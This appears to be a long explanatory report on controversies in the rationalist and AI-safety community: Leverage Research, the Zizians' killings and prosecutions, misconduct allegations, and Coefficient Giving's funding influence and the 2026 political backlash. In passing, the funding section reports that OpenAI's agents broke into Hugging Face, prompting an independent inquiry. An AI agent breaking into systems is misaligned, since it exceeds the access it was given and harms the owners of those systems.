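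Anders started from his own theory, Connection Theory. According to it, everyone wants certain things for their own sake, and the mind arranges its beliefs so that all of these still seem attainable. For example, a man who needs his father's respect and sees no ordinary way to get it would adopt a belief that leaves a way open, perhaps that his father will respect him once he is rich. Arguing would not change this belief until he saw another way to get the respect. The theory never gained a following among academic psychologists.

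Members also practised belief reporting, in which a person tries to say a sentence such as "I am good at my job" while intending to say only what they believe, and notices whether the words come easily. If they don't, a helper suggests other sentences until one seems to explain the difficulty. Because the helper chooses the sentences, someone under pressure may come to accept a suggested belief as their own.

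Many members lived and worked together, and spent much of their time examining one another's minds in this way. Someone who knew a member's worst fears could also be that member's housemate or have a say in their career.

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a member from 2017 to 2019, published *My Experience with Leverage Research*. She wrote that some members believed they were among the very few people with a workable plan to save the world. The group split into factions, which began to suspect one another of planting harmful influences in people's minds. Her faction spent hours at a time trying to identify and remove these "demons". Curzi described lasting psychological harm after she left, and said she had been afraid to speak because of an agreement about what former members could disclose.

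Others remembered it differently. A former manager who writes as Cathleen published a long defence that December, arguing that ambitious projects are bound to go wrong in places and that outsiders' hostility had also hurt former staff.

Leverage had broken up the old arrangement in 2019, and a smaller organisation kept the name and turned to the history of science. After Curzi's post, it held an inquiry into the earlier period and reported that members' experiences had varied widely. Anders wrote that some of the research had studied how people affect one another through subtle nonverbal cues, and that this work could be psychologically dangerous. So the two sides agree about much of what members did but disagree about how many people it harmed. An inquiry set up by Leverage itself was unlikely to settle that disagreement.

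### The Zizians' quarrel with Berkeley

Outsiders named the Zizians after Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer who came to the Bay Area from Alaska in about 2016. Those it refers to don't use the name, and deny that they have a leader or even that they are a group. LaSota had hoped to work on AI safety and had attended a CFAR workshop. She and some friends tried living on boats to avoid paying Bay Area rents.

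Her blog combined veganism and anarchism with a theory that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting interests. She disagreed with MIRI's programme partly over animals. An AI that faithfully carried out human wishes might keep farming them forever, so someone who counts animal and human suffering equally could regard successful alignment as a catastrophe.

LaSota and her friends also made unproven accusations that the Berkeley institutions discriminated against transgender people and that MIRI used donors' money to pay off someone who had alleged sexual misconduct.

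On 15 November 2019 LaSota and three others went to a camp in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, where CFAR was holding a reunion for former workshop participants. They wore robes and Guy Fawkes masks, handed out leaflets and blocked the entrance with vehicles. A group of children was also using the camp. Deputies arrested all four, and prosecutors charged them with offences including false imprisonment. The four sued, saying deputies had mistreated them.

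LaSota later stopped appearing in court. In August 2022 the Coast Guard searched San Francisco Bay after a report that she had fallen from a boat. An obituary followed, but she was alive.

### Six deaths

That November, according to prosecutors, several of her associates attacked Curtis Lind, who owned the land in Vallejo, California, where they lived. Lind survived and shot two of them, one fatally. On New Year's Eve someone killed Richard and Rita Zajko in their Pennsylvania home. Their only child, Michelle, was an associate of LaSota.

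The remaining deaths came within three days of each other in January 2025. Someone killed Lind in Vallejo before he could testify about the 2022 attack. Then, in Vermont, Border Patrol agents stopped a car carrying Teresa Youngblut and Felix Bauckholt. Prosecutors say Youngblut opened fire. Agent David Maland died, and another agent fatally shot Bauckholt and wounded Youngblut, according to WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026).

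The usual figure of six deaths therefore includes two of the group's members, one shot by Lind and the other by the agent. Prosecutors have charged someone over each of the four deaths outside the group, but no convictions have been reported.

The last charges came in Pennsylvania, where the Delaware County district attorney, Tanner Rouse, charged Michelle Zajko with first-degree murder and conspiracy on 24 June 2026. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* quotes him as saying, "We don't have a smoking gun." He thinks she was in the house but does not know who was with her. Law&Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down* reports that investigators aren't sure who fired.

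His evidence includes a neighbour's doorbell camera recording of two people arriving. After federal officials enhanced the sound, investigators heard one of them say "Mom". The pair left nine minutes later. Two shell casings in the house matched a gun also fired at Zajko's home in Vermont, though police have not found the gun, according to PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026). Zajko's phone stayed in Vermont that night. Investigators also say they recovered a list she wrote of mistakes made around the killings, such as leaving the casings behind and not sending fake texts from the phone.

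If the list is genuine and means what investigators say, it is far stronger than the other evidence. A defence lawyer will presumably dispute both points. Zajko wrote in an open letter in April 2025, more than a year before the charges, that she did not murder her parents.

### Where the prosecutions stand

Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank on 16 February 2025, after a landowner in western Maryland found them living in box trucks. A year later, seven people connected with the group were in jail in three states, and none had gone to trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. The latest reports of each case give this position:

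| Defendant | Charge | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Two members, California | Attack on Lind in 2022 and the death that followed | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Another member, California | Murder of Lind in 2025 | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Zajko, Pennsylvania | Murder of her parents, and conspiracy | Charged in June 2026, while in custody in Maryland |
| Zajko, federal court in Vermont | Lying to a gun dealer | Nothing on the docket after the complaint by February 2026 |
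| Youngblut, federal court in Vermont | Murder of Maland | Pleaded not guilty; hearing on 28 September 2026 |
| LaSota, federal court in Maryland | Having guns and ammunition while a fugitive | Pleaded not guilty; judge refused release on 24 November 2026 |
| LaSota, Zajko and Blank, Maryland state court | Gun, LSD and trespassing charges | Suspended for LaSota in August 2026, and also for Blank |

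Youngblut could face execution if a jury convicts her. Her September hearing was the first in more than a year (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026). In July her lawyer told the court that the government had handed over little of its evidence after 18 months (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). He also feared that officers might delete material from their personal phones. Zajko, whom authorities accuse of supplying the guns, claims that police arrested the three in Maryland to stop them from clearing Youngblut.

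According to Law&Crime, Zajko was in jail in Maryland when Rouse announced the murder charges, and formal talks about bringing her to Pennsylvania had not yet begun. Andy Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* reports that the Maryland state case was suspended. Ngo is openly hostile to the defendants, so his reports are more useful for court dates than for judgements of character. He also writes that Blank has been free on bond since February, but CBS News' *Daughter with ties to cultlike group charged in parents' murder in Pennsylvania* still placed all three in custody in June.

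LaSota faces no charge over any of the deaths. In November she dismissed her court-appointed lawyer, a decision Fenton (2026) reported in the Baltimore Banner in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. Judge James Bredar warned her that this was a big mistake. Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*, gives the maximum sentence as 15 years, but LaSota's former lawyer estimated that the guidelines would call for 15 to 21 months. LaSota had already spent just over 21 months in custody when Bredar refused to release her.

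Bredar denied her release on the grounds that she was dangerous and might flee. Ngo reports in *Judge denies trans death cult leader's release* that she was already a fugitive from courts in California and Pennsylvania when police arrested her. The Pennsylvania case dates from January 2023, when police investigating the Zajko deaths found her in a hotel and charged her with obstructing them. She was released after a court lowered her bail, then missed her later hearings.

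### Reports of sexual misconduct

In February 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in *TIME* that seven women connected with effective altruism had described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. The next month Ellen Huet reported similar accounts from eight women in *Bloomberg Businessweek*, with more about the Bay Area's rationalists and AI-safety researchers. Some of the women said that men with influence over jobs or grants had pursued them, and that people who complained became unwelcome while the men kept their friends and positions. Most of these allegations have never reached a court.

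Some complaints had already gone to people inside the community. CFAR had a council of workshop alumni that handled disputes between alumni. The council investigated one man's conduct and let him keep attending events. In 2018 former partners of his published accounts of abuse, and CFAR then banned him, admitted that the council had failed and disbanded it. Members of such a council are volunteers who may know both parties. They cannot make anyone give evidence, and they risk a libel suit if they publish their findings.

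The Centre for Effective Altruism had paid staff to handle complaints, and they could bar people from its conferences. But one of the women in *TIME* had described the behaviour of a man who was a trustee of the centre's parent charity. A member of the complaints team, who was employed by the same charity, had known about his behaviour since 2021. The trustee identified himself and resigned in February 2023, and the staff member acknowledged mistakes in how she had handled the complaint.

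The parent charity then brought in outside investigators to review how its staff had handled the complaint. Event organisers now share more information about people they have excluded, as with Lightcone's list. This makes it harder for a banned person to move to another gathering, but it also makes a mistaken ban more harmful, particularly if the person can't find out what the complaint was or appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the original decision.

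Some members objected that the articles blamed a whole movement for the conduct of men who were barely part of it, or whom organisers had already banned. Others disliked the suggestion that polyamory, which is common in these circles, was itself a cause. Women who had complained could fairly answer that a man banned from conferences can still live in a shared house and keep the friendships through which people hear about work.

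### The comparison with cults

Journalists often call the Zizians a cult, and some apply the word to rationalists in general. The religious scholar Greg Epstein pointed to the movement's money and the size of its ambitions, and asked the *New York Times* how much more "cult-y" it would have to be. But both are common in Silicon Valley, so a more useful test is how much a group controls its members' lives and what they lose by leaving.

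By that test, the wider community does not much resemble a cult. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents to LessWrong's 2024 census never attend a meetup, so they can leave by no longer visiting the site. Leverage, as Curzi describes it, comes much closer, because leaving could mean giving up her job, her home and the people who knew her best. LaSota's associates lived together in trucks and had cut many of their ties to other people. Anna Salamon of CFAR has compared their beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. They would reject that description, and the evidence about who led whom has yet to come out at a trial.

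### What might explain it

Thousands of people believe that AI may soon kill everyone and live ordinary lives, so the belief doesn't explain misconduct by itself, though it is the explanation people give first. Of the readers who answered Alexander's 2025 survey, 43% were at least somewhat worried about AI, and few of them have ever joined any group. The belief could still make a bad group worse, because almost any sacrifice, including sleep, privacy or somebody else's rights, can look small compared with everyone dying. To find out, researchers would have to compare groups that share the belief but differ in how their members live.

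The role of shared housing and work is easier to test, because some Leverage members lived in its houses and others didn't, and a researcher could ask both groups how they fared. A more recent case is Nonlinear, a small AI-safety charity. In September 2023 Ben Pace of Lightcone published an investigation of it, based on the complaints of two former employees who had lived and travelled with its founders. The founders denied the main allegations in a long reply that December. Whoever was right, the employees relied on largely the same people for work, housing and company, which made an ordinary dispute about pay much harder to contain.

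Isolation may result from extreme views rather than cause them. Someone who adopts such views may then drop friends who object, or may lose the friends first and then have nobody to object. Dated messages would show which came first, and the prosecutions may make some of them public. Rouse, for instance, says that Zajko fell out with her parents in early 2022 and became involved with LaSota's circle in the same year. If the estrangement came first, the group can't have caused it.

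Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer who interviewed former members of several of these groups for *Asterisk* in 2025, traced part of the problem to a promise in the Sequences. Readers learn that most people think badly and that there is an art of thinking better, and some then look for a teacher. People who have learned to trust argument over common sense are easily led by whoever argues best, and a clever leader can find reasons for nearly anything. If deference is the cause, organisations whose boards can overrule a founder should go wrong less often than those without such a board.

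Chance is harder to rule out than it sounds. The US homicide rate is roughly 5 per 100,000 people a year. A random group of 6,000 Americans, about the number who answered Alexander's survey, would therefore see

6,000 × 10 × 5 / 100,000 = 3

killings in ten years, against the four that prosecutors attribute to people around LaSota. Educated people with jobs kill far less often than average, so the fair comparison is well below three. More importantly, chance would scatter the killings among people who didn't know each other. Here they all involve one small circle, so something about that circle needs explaining. Whether the rationalist community produces such circles unusually often is a separate question, and a single violent one is too few to answer it.

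The same arithmetic matters for sexual misconduct. The journalists' counts of seven and eight women have no denominator and may overlap. In the 2024 census, 92% of respondents were male at birth, or more than eleven for every woman. Even if rationalist men behaved like other men and people mixed evenly, each woman would meet far more men who harass than she would in a balanced group. A survey of everyone at the Berkeley institutions, with questions taken from a national survey, could show whether the men behave worse than average or the women are just outnumbered, though the women would be right to want something done in either case.

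Some critics blame the ideas themselves. Huet wrote that the movement's taste for extremes can "provide cover for destructive or despicable behavior". In LaSota's case, critics point to a theory of decision-making that Yudkowsky developed, in which a person chooses as if deciding how they would act in every similar situation. Someone known never to give in to threats gives others less reason to threaten them. LaSota took this much further and concluded that one should fight back against any coercion, whatever the consequences. That only works if the other side can foresee the response and would back down because of it, and a landlord seeking unpaid rent or a police officer stopping a car usually can't foresee it.

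Rationalists reply that thousands of people read the same essays without hurting anyone, that Berkeley's institutions had excluded LaSota, and that members had posted warnings about her circle online before the deaths of 2025. This is a good answer to the charge that the institutions approved of her, but a weaker defence of how they dealt with danger, because workshop organisers can turn someone away but cannot monitor what that person does next. Excluding LaSota may also have left the people around her with fewer friends who could argue with her.

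## Coefficient Giving: the largest funder and the dispute over its influence

MIRI, CFAR, Redwood and Lightcone have all taken large grants from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and most of its money comes from one married couple. Allies of President Trump now accuse the movement around it of manufacturing fear of AI.

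### Whose money it is

Dustin Moskovitz helped his roommate Mark Zuckerberg launch Facebook in 2004 and later co-founded the project-management software company Asana. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011, and she chairs it. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) puts his own net worth at $10 billion and the couple's at $20 billion. They intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth while they are alive, and had given more than $5 billion by the time Tuna was interviewed for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

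Good Ventures has no staff. The couple instead partnered with GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded in 2007. Their joint project became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna chairs it and Moskovitz sits on the board. For most of its history it worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Its staff picked the recipients, but the couple could refuse to pay, so its grant pages usually describe a grant as "recommended".

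The new name is meant to attract other donors. These donors gave over $100 million on Coefficient's advice in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. Most of that money went to global health, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, so the AI grants probably still depend almost entirely on Moskovitz and Tuna.

### How a grant gets made

Coefficient's staff first choose causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little philanthropic money it already gets, and how much additional money would help. Coefficient Giving (2025) uses lead poisoning as its example. Lead kills around a million people a year, but donors were spending only $10–15 million a year on the problem. After Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by about 30%, which suggested that it could be solved.

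AI safety did well on the first two questions when Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2015, because the possible harm was enormous and hardly anyone was funding the work. The third was much harder to answer because nobody can directly measure whether a grant has made an AI catastrophe less likely. For causes like this, the staff set intermediate goals, compare proposals by judgement and rank them.

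Coefficient takes applications, but most of its AI grants start with its staff searching for people to fund, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written after August 2026, Coefficient's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking explains that one grantmaker investigates the proposal and a typical grant then needs the active approval of only one other person. Coefficient approved $10 million 12 days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, to help him set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

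The grants have also grown. Coefficient recently approved its largest AI-safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient's staff also encourage groups they already support to ask for more. They recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

Coefficient gives two reasons for hurrying. Its head of AI grantmaking thinks very powerful AI may be only a few years away, and also expects many new donors, whose money will do more good if there are already organisations able to use it. But quick decisions leave less time to find a proposal's flaws. According to the bulletin, 70 staff work on AI safety, so committing $1 billion in a year works out at over $14 million each. Coefficient says a lack of staff time stops it from doing more.

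### Counting the AI-safety money

Open Philanthropy's early AI grants were small. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that this was more than all its other AI-safety grants put together. The latest figures are much larger:

| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168M | Coefficient's own total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
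| 2025 | $351M | The same |
| 2025 | $400M | The bulletin's total of public grants from two Coefficient funds |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | Coefficient's forecast, including $352M committed in August alone |

Fieldbuilding means training and recruiting people, and supporting the organisations that do it. The bulletin's total may be higher than Coefficient's because one of the two funds it includes covers global catastrophic risks more generally. Coefficient also makes grants for AI policy, but doesn't mention them in its description of the totals.

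A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-compiled page, cites about $50 million for technical research in 2024 and another estimate of $63.6 million for a somewhat broader category. Someone arguing that Coefficient dominates the field can therefore quote a figure three times as high as someone arguing that safety research is short of money, and both figures can be correct.

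Coefficient also includes a grant's full amount in its totals when it commits the money. Epoch's $68 million grant covers three years, or about $23 million a year. The rise to $1 billion therefore overstates how much more work Coefficient's grantees will do in 2026.

The bulletin's figures for eleven funders add up to about $550 million in 2025, which puts Coefficient's share of the field at an estimated 73%. Using Coefficient's own total of $351 million lowers the share to about 70%. For 2026 the bulletin expects about $1.8 billion, with 56% from Coefficient. Coefficient's grants are growing very fast, but the bulletin expects the other funders' grants to grow faster. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, would direct $350 million, up from $60 million, and the OpenAI Foundation would give $250 million after giving nothing in 2025.

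These figures are rough. The Longview forecast is double what Longview moved in the first half of the year. According to the bulletin, some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient supports a charity that makes its own grants. The bulletin leaves out government research grants, AI companies' own safety teams and direct gifts from individuals, such as Moskovitz's $10 million to MIRI. But in 2025 the next largest funder gave less than a sixth as much as Coefficient, so Coefficient would still rank first after any plausible correction.

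### A seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI was a nonprofit barely a year old when it asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed giving it $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it liked, and having Karnofsky, its own executive director at the time, join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

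*OpenAI general support* (2017) states openly that Open Philanthropy expected the grant's main benefits to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and that the case for the grant depended on those benefits. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage work on alignment and future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped to get to know leading researchers and make safety a more respectable subject.

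Open Philanthropy had some doubts about OpenAI. OpenAI's founders had first talked about distributing AI as widely as possible, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous. It no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, but expected there might be some later.

The page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy and living in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grant might have been a good idea anyway, but a public body would be unlikely to let someone with those ties lead the negotiations.

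Hoffman thought OpenAI had got the better of the deal. He argued that if the sum did not mean much to OpenAI, it must have wanted something other than money, most obviously the approval of a funder known for worrying about AI. Open Philanthropy would find it harder to call OpenAI reckless after backing it.

Little public evidence shows what Karnofsky achieved. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had looked at messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky said that he had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter added that it is hard to show what any one director has changed.

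The same commenter gave effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. It would more likely have raised its next round of money sooner, or got more from its first backers. Another reader objected that research at the frontier depends on luck. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a ball, where each has perhaps a 1% chance of being a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough in n draws is

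1 − 0.99^n.

With $100 million, OpenAI would have had a 63% chance of succeeding, and another $30 million would have raised it to 73%. With the $1 billion its founders had talked of providing, it would have been almost certain to succeed, and the grant would have made no difference. The argument therefore depends on how much of that billion OpenAI could have raised. The first commenter also disputed the comparison, because investors will pay for a good story and modest progress long before a breakthrough.

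Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked for him at Open Philanthropy, succeeded him, according to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. In November 2023 she and three other directors fired Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

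Open Philanthropy had planned to ask at the end of the grant whether OpenAI was still a leading AI group and whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did. OpenAI is plainly still a leading group, but nobody has shown much evidence about whether the partnership changed its behavior. The money did buy access, but when safety-minded directors tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive, the staff and investors proved more powerful than the board.

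### The 2024 withdrawal

In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna decided to stop funding several kinds of work. Good Ventures announced that the cuts came to less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that it had expanded too quickly, that its leaders lacked the time or energy for so many subjects, and that it wanted to concentrate on those they believed in more strongly. It also said that it, and not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

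The announcement did not list the areas. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologised to the groups affected. He named one subject, the possible moral status of digital minds, which his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. Readers of Berger's post, *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), named some of the others, including wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates. Parts of the rationalist community also lost their funding.

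Moskovitz answered critics in the comments for hours. He said that every unusual grant took up some of his attention as well as his money, and that the attention was harder to spare when he wasn't convinced of the grant himself. He gave the example of insect welfare, which he had thought about for a long time without being persuaded that it should come before the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs. He would prefer a donor who felt strongly about it to take over. He had deferred to his advisers for years, "until it became too much".

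Some readers thought he was mostly worried about his reputation. He replied that the attacks he had in mind came from effective altruists, who wanted to argue about each decision and wrote to him both privately and in public. He admitted he was anxious about retribution for his national political work, but gave this as an example of something he was willing to bear.

A cut of under 5% was minor for Good Ventures. The couple gave $600 million or more in 2025, and 5% of that is about $30 million. But Good Ventures had supplied much of the money in some smaller fields. It had paid for much of the work on invertebrates and wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a research charity. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, another discussion on the forum, includes a report that the Navigation Fund had promised to keep the insect work going through 2026, while the other invertebrate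 and wild-animal projects had no secure funding.

Lightcone was the best-known rationalist organization to lose funding. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had recommended $2.96 million for it over two years: $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. Open Philanthropy had therefore started to withdraw before Good Ventures announced anything. The total was almost $1.5 million a year, not far short of the $2 million that Lightcone now needs from donors.

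Habryka wrote in his 2025 appeal that Coefficient seems to keep "some kind of blacklist" and that several past funders stopped giving because of political or institutional constraints, not because they thought less of Lightcone's work. Eli Rose, the grantmaker who used to handle Lightcone, said that Good Ventures had stopped funding the whole area before Open Philanthropy decided whether to renew Lightcone's grant, and that he was not sure what Open Philanthropy would have decided.

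Habryka had spent years on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, two programmes meant to help other donors give money away. He said Open Philanthropy had discouraged him and, after six months of delay, told him it would fund nothing at Lightcone except LessWrong. He therefore held it largely responsible for the field's dependence on one donor. Another reader replied that Jaan Tallinn, who was already paying for the grants, was the natural person to pay for the programmes too. Habryka said this view was not crazy, but that Lightspeed had been meant to bring in donors besides Tallinn.

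Moskovitz agreed that being the only large funder was bad for everyone and took much of the responsibility. He also accepted Habryka's report that people had become more cautious about what they said and did. "There is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions," he wrote, though he had not intended one. Berger called relying so much on one funder a structural risk.

In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed its position and said it would again consider funding research on digital minds, more right-of-centre work on AI policy and a few smaller subjects. Moskovitz is also supporting some of the people he had stopped funding. Besides his gift to MIRI, he is one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new grantmaking platform, according to the bulletin.

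### One donor behind many voices

The withdrawal showed how much could depend on what two people found convincing. Critics of Coefficient's influence worry that public debate may also depend on their views, in ways that are harder to see.

The strongest version of the charge assumes that every researcher, congressional adviser and journalist with Coefficient's money says what they believe. Coefficient still chose which of them could afford to spend years on the subject. People who think AI could kill everyone were more likely to get a grant than people who think the idea is silly, so after ten years many more people are paid to work on that danger than would have been otherwise. A politician then hears the same warning from a think tank, a staff member and a newspaper, and mistakes it for agreement among independent experts.

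Suppose a senator thinks an expert is twice as likely to raise the alarm if a danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, three independent alarms should multiply her odds that it is real by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. But if a funder picked all three experts because they were already alarmed, it could have found three such people whether or not the danger was real, so the number of alarms should barely change her odds. She would have to look at their arguments and data, which might still be good.

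Tuna confirmed to Stanford PACS that Coefficient supports journalism about where AI is heading, policy think tanks, and a "talent pipeline" into government, universities and civil society. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Coefficient's grantees also help investigate AI companies. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, took part in the independent inquiry after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

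Scholars studied this network before it became a political issue. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors examined the community's forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities support one another, and that the same people build the community, produce its knowledge and carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. A newcomer might learn about AI risk on a forum, win an essay prize, get a research grant and then be cited on the forum by the next newcomer, judged at each stage by people who already take the danger seriously.

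That describes much of what happens in Berkeley well. It is less useful for deciding whether the community is right, since climate scientists also train their successors, judge one another's work and advise governments. How often outsiders can test the claims matters more. In AI safety, anyone with access to a model can check an experiment on it, but nobody can check an estimated 10% chance of extinction in the same way.

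In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman argues that the effective altruism movement has, from the beginning, talked to the public and new recruits about global poverty while its core members were interested in AI, existential risk and the transhumanist ideas of Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

The early overlap with LessWrong gives Gleiberman's argument some support, but Tuna's history fits it less well. Tuna says that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health, and that she did not fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI until she had watched several years of progress. Open Philanthropy also published its reasons for funding AI safety from the start. It listed a $30 million grant to OpenAI on its website and disclosed shared living arrangements, which it probably would not have done if it were hiding the subject.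 Gleiberman may be right that many recruits joined because of malaria and stayed because of AI, but they could have changed their minds without being deceived.

### The campaign of September 2026

Few people outside this world cared about the argument until Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. His warning had more than 100 million views, and a few days later Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. The Standard carried an explainer by the news agency AFP on effective altruism, which had become "one of the most contested ideas in Washington".

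The Defense Department had joined in with a post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the movement's ideology was "pretty dystopian", and David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, wrote that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

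A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then began to circulate in the White House. According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, the memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network and calls their connections "the Anthropic knot".

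Coefficient Giving has close, publicly known ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky ran the funder, which Dario Amodei advised. He also used to live with Amodei and married Amodei's sister. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient, sat on Anthropic's board until he resigned over a conflict with his policy work. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. These ties matter when judging Coefficient's advice on AI policy, because tougher rules could help or hurt a company in which the funder's friends and main donors have had a stake.

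Calling Amodei a founder of effective altruism is much less fair. The movement grew from the work of Singer, Ord, MacAskill and the people who started GiveWell. Amodei says he isn't a member, and Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. Given their friends and relations, these denials seem a little unconvincing, but close ties to the movement don't make him a founder.

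The line about shrimp is out of date for the main donor, Good Ventures, which stopped funding work on farmed shrimp in 2024, partly because Moskovitz was not convinced by it. Good Ventures stopped funding work on digital minds at the same time, but has since become willing to fund it again. The complaint about foreigners is accurate in a sense, but Coefficient has good reason to pay for malaria prevention in poor countries, since a dollar saves more lives there.

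Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics think the campaign is meant to discredit public worry about AI before Congress can legislate in response. The administration fears losing ground to China and upsetting a stock market that AI companies have driven up. Effective altruists are also an easy target. About 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey were left-leaning, and most were young, white, male and highly educated.

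The campaign does not seem to have worked quickly. A *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI carried at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. One poll can't show whether the attacks changed anyone's mind, but it does show that the worry is far more widespread than effective altruism, and very few of the people who share it can have received a grant.

Like Trump's allies, a Democratic donor with money in an AI company attacked the movement, telling Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". The donor had a financial reason to oppose regulation, as do many of the movement's loudest critics in Silicon Valley. Ahmed and her co-authors wanted to know how far to trust the field's claims, and one can take that question seriously without opposing regulation of AI companies.

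### Disclosure, disagreement and lobbying

Coefficient's defenders often begin with its openness. Few foundations would have published the page about the OpenAI grant. Most of Coefficient's AI grants in 2025 also seem to have been public. Those the bulletin found added up to more than Coefficient's own total, although the two figures cover slightly different work. The bulletin's compiler could not find out how much Coefficient had given in unpublished grants.

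Coefficient has become less open. It used to publish notes of nearly every conversation its staff had with experts. In 2025 it wrote that "radical transparency didn't scale well", which was one reason for dropping the word "Open" from its name. The single database of all grants is gone, and each fund now displays its own featured grants. InfluenceWatch, a critical site run by a conservative research group, notes that Tuna formed a new nonprofit called Open Philanthropy Advisors at the end of 2024 and that the announcement of the new name did not mention it. The omission may have an innocent explanation, but outsiders have had to work harder since the name change to trace where the money goes.

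Disclosure also has to reach the people who need it. A grants page helps someone who already suspects a connection, but not a newspaper reader who isn't told who paid the reporter, or a senator who doesn't know who pays her new adviser.

Another defence is that the people Coefficient funds disagree with one another, often bitterly. It has funded both MIRI, which wants superintelligence banned, and OpenAI, which is trying to build it. In 2025 three former Epoch researchers started Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate as much human work as possible, a goal an AI-safety funder would be unlikely to choose. Habryka told Moskovitz in public that Open Philanthropy might have done a great deal of harm.

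All of this is hard to reconcile with the idea that Coefficient dictates what people say. But the money is spread less evenly than the opinions. Open Philanthropy has given MIRI $15.9 million in total. Its recent grants to Resolution, Redwood, Epoch and Tsimerman come to more than $308 million, and none of these groups exists to stop AI. Coefficient therefore mostly funds research and measurement and gives very little to the campaign to halt development. This counts against the claim by Trump's allies that it bankrolls people who want AI stopped. It does not answer the scholars, because nearly all of these groups agree that the danger is worth devoting a career to, and Coefficient funds few people who think it imaginary.

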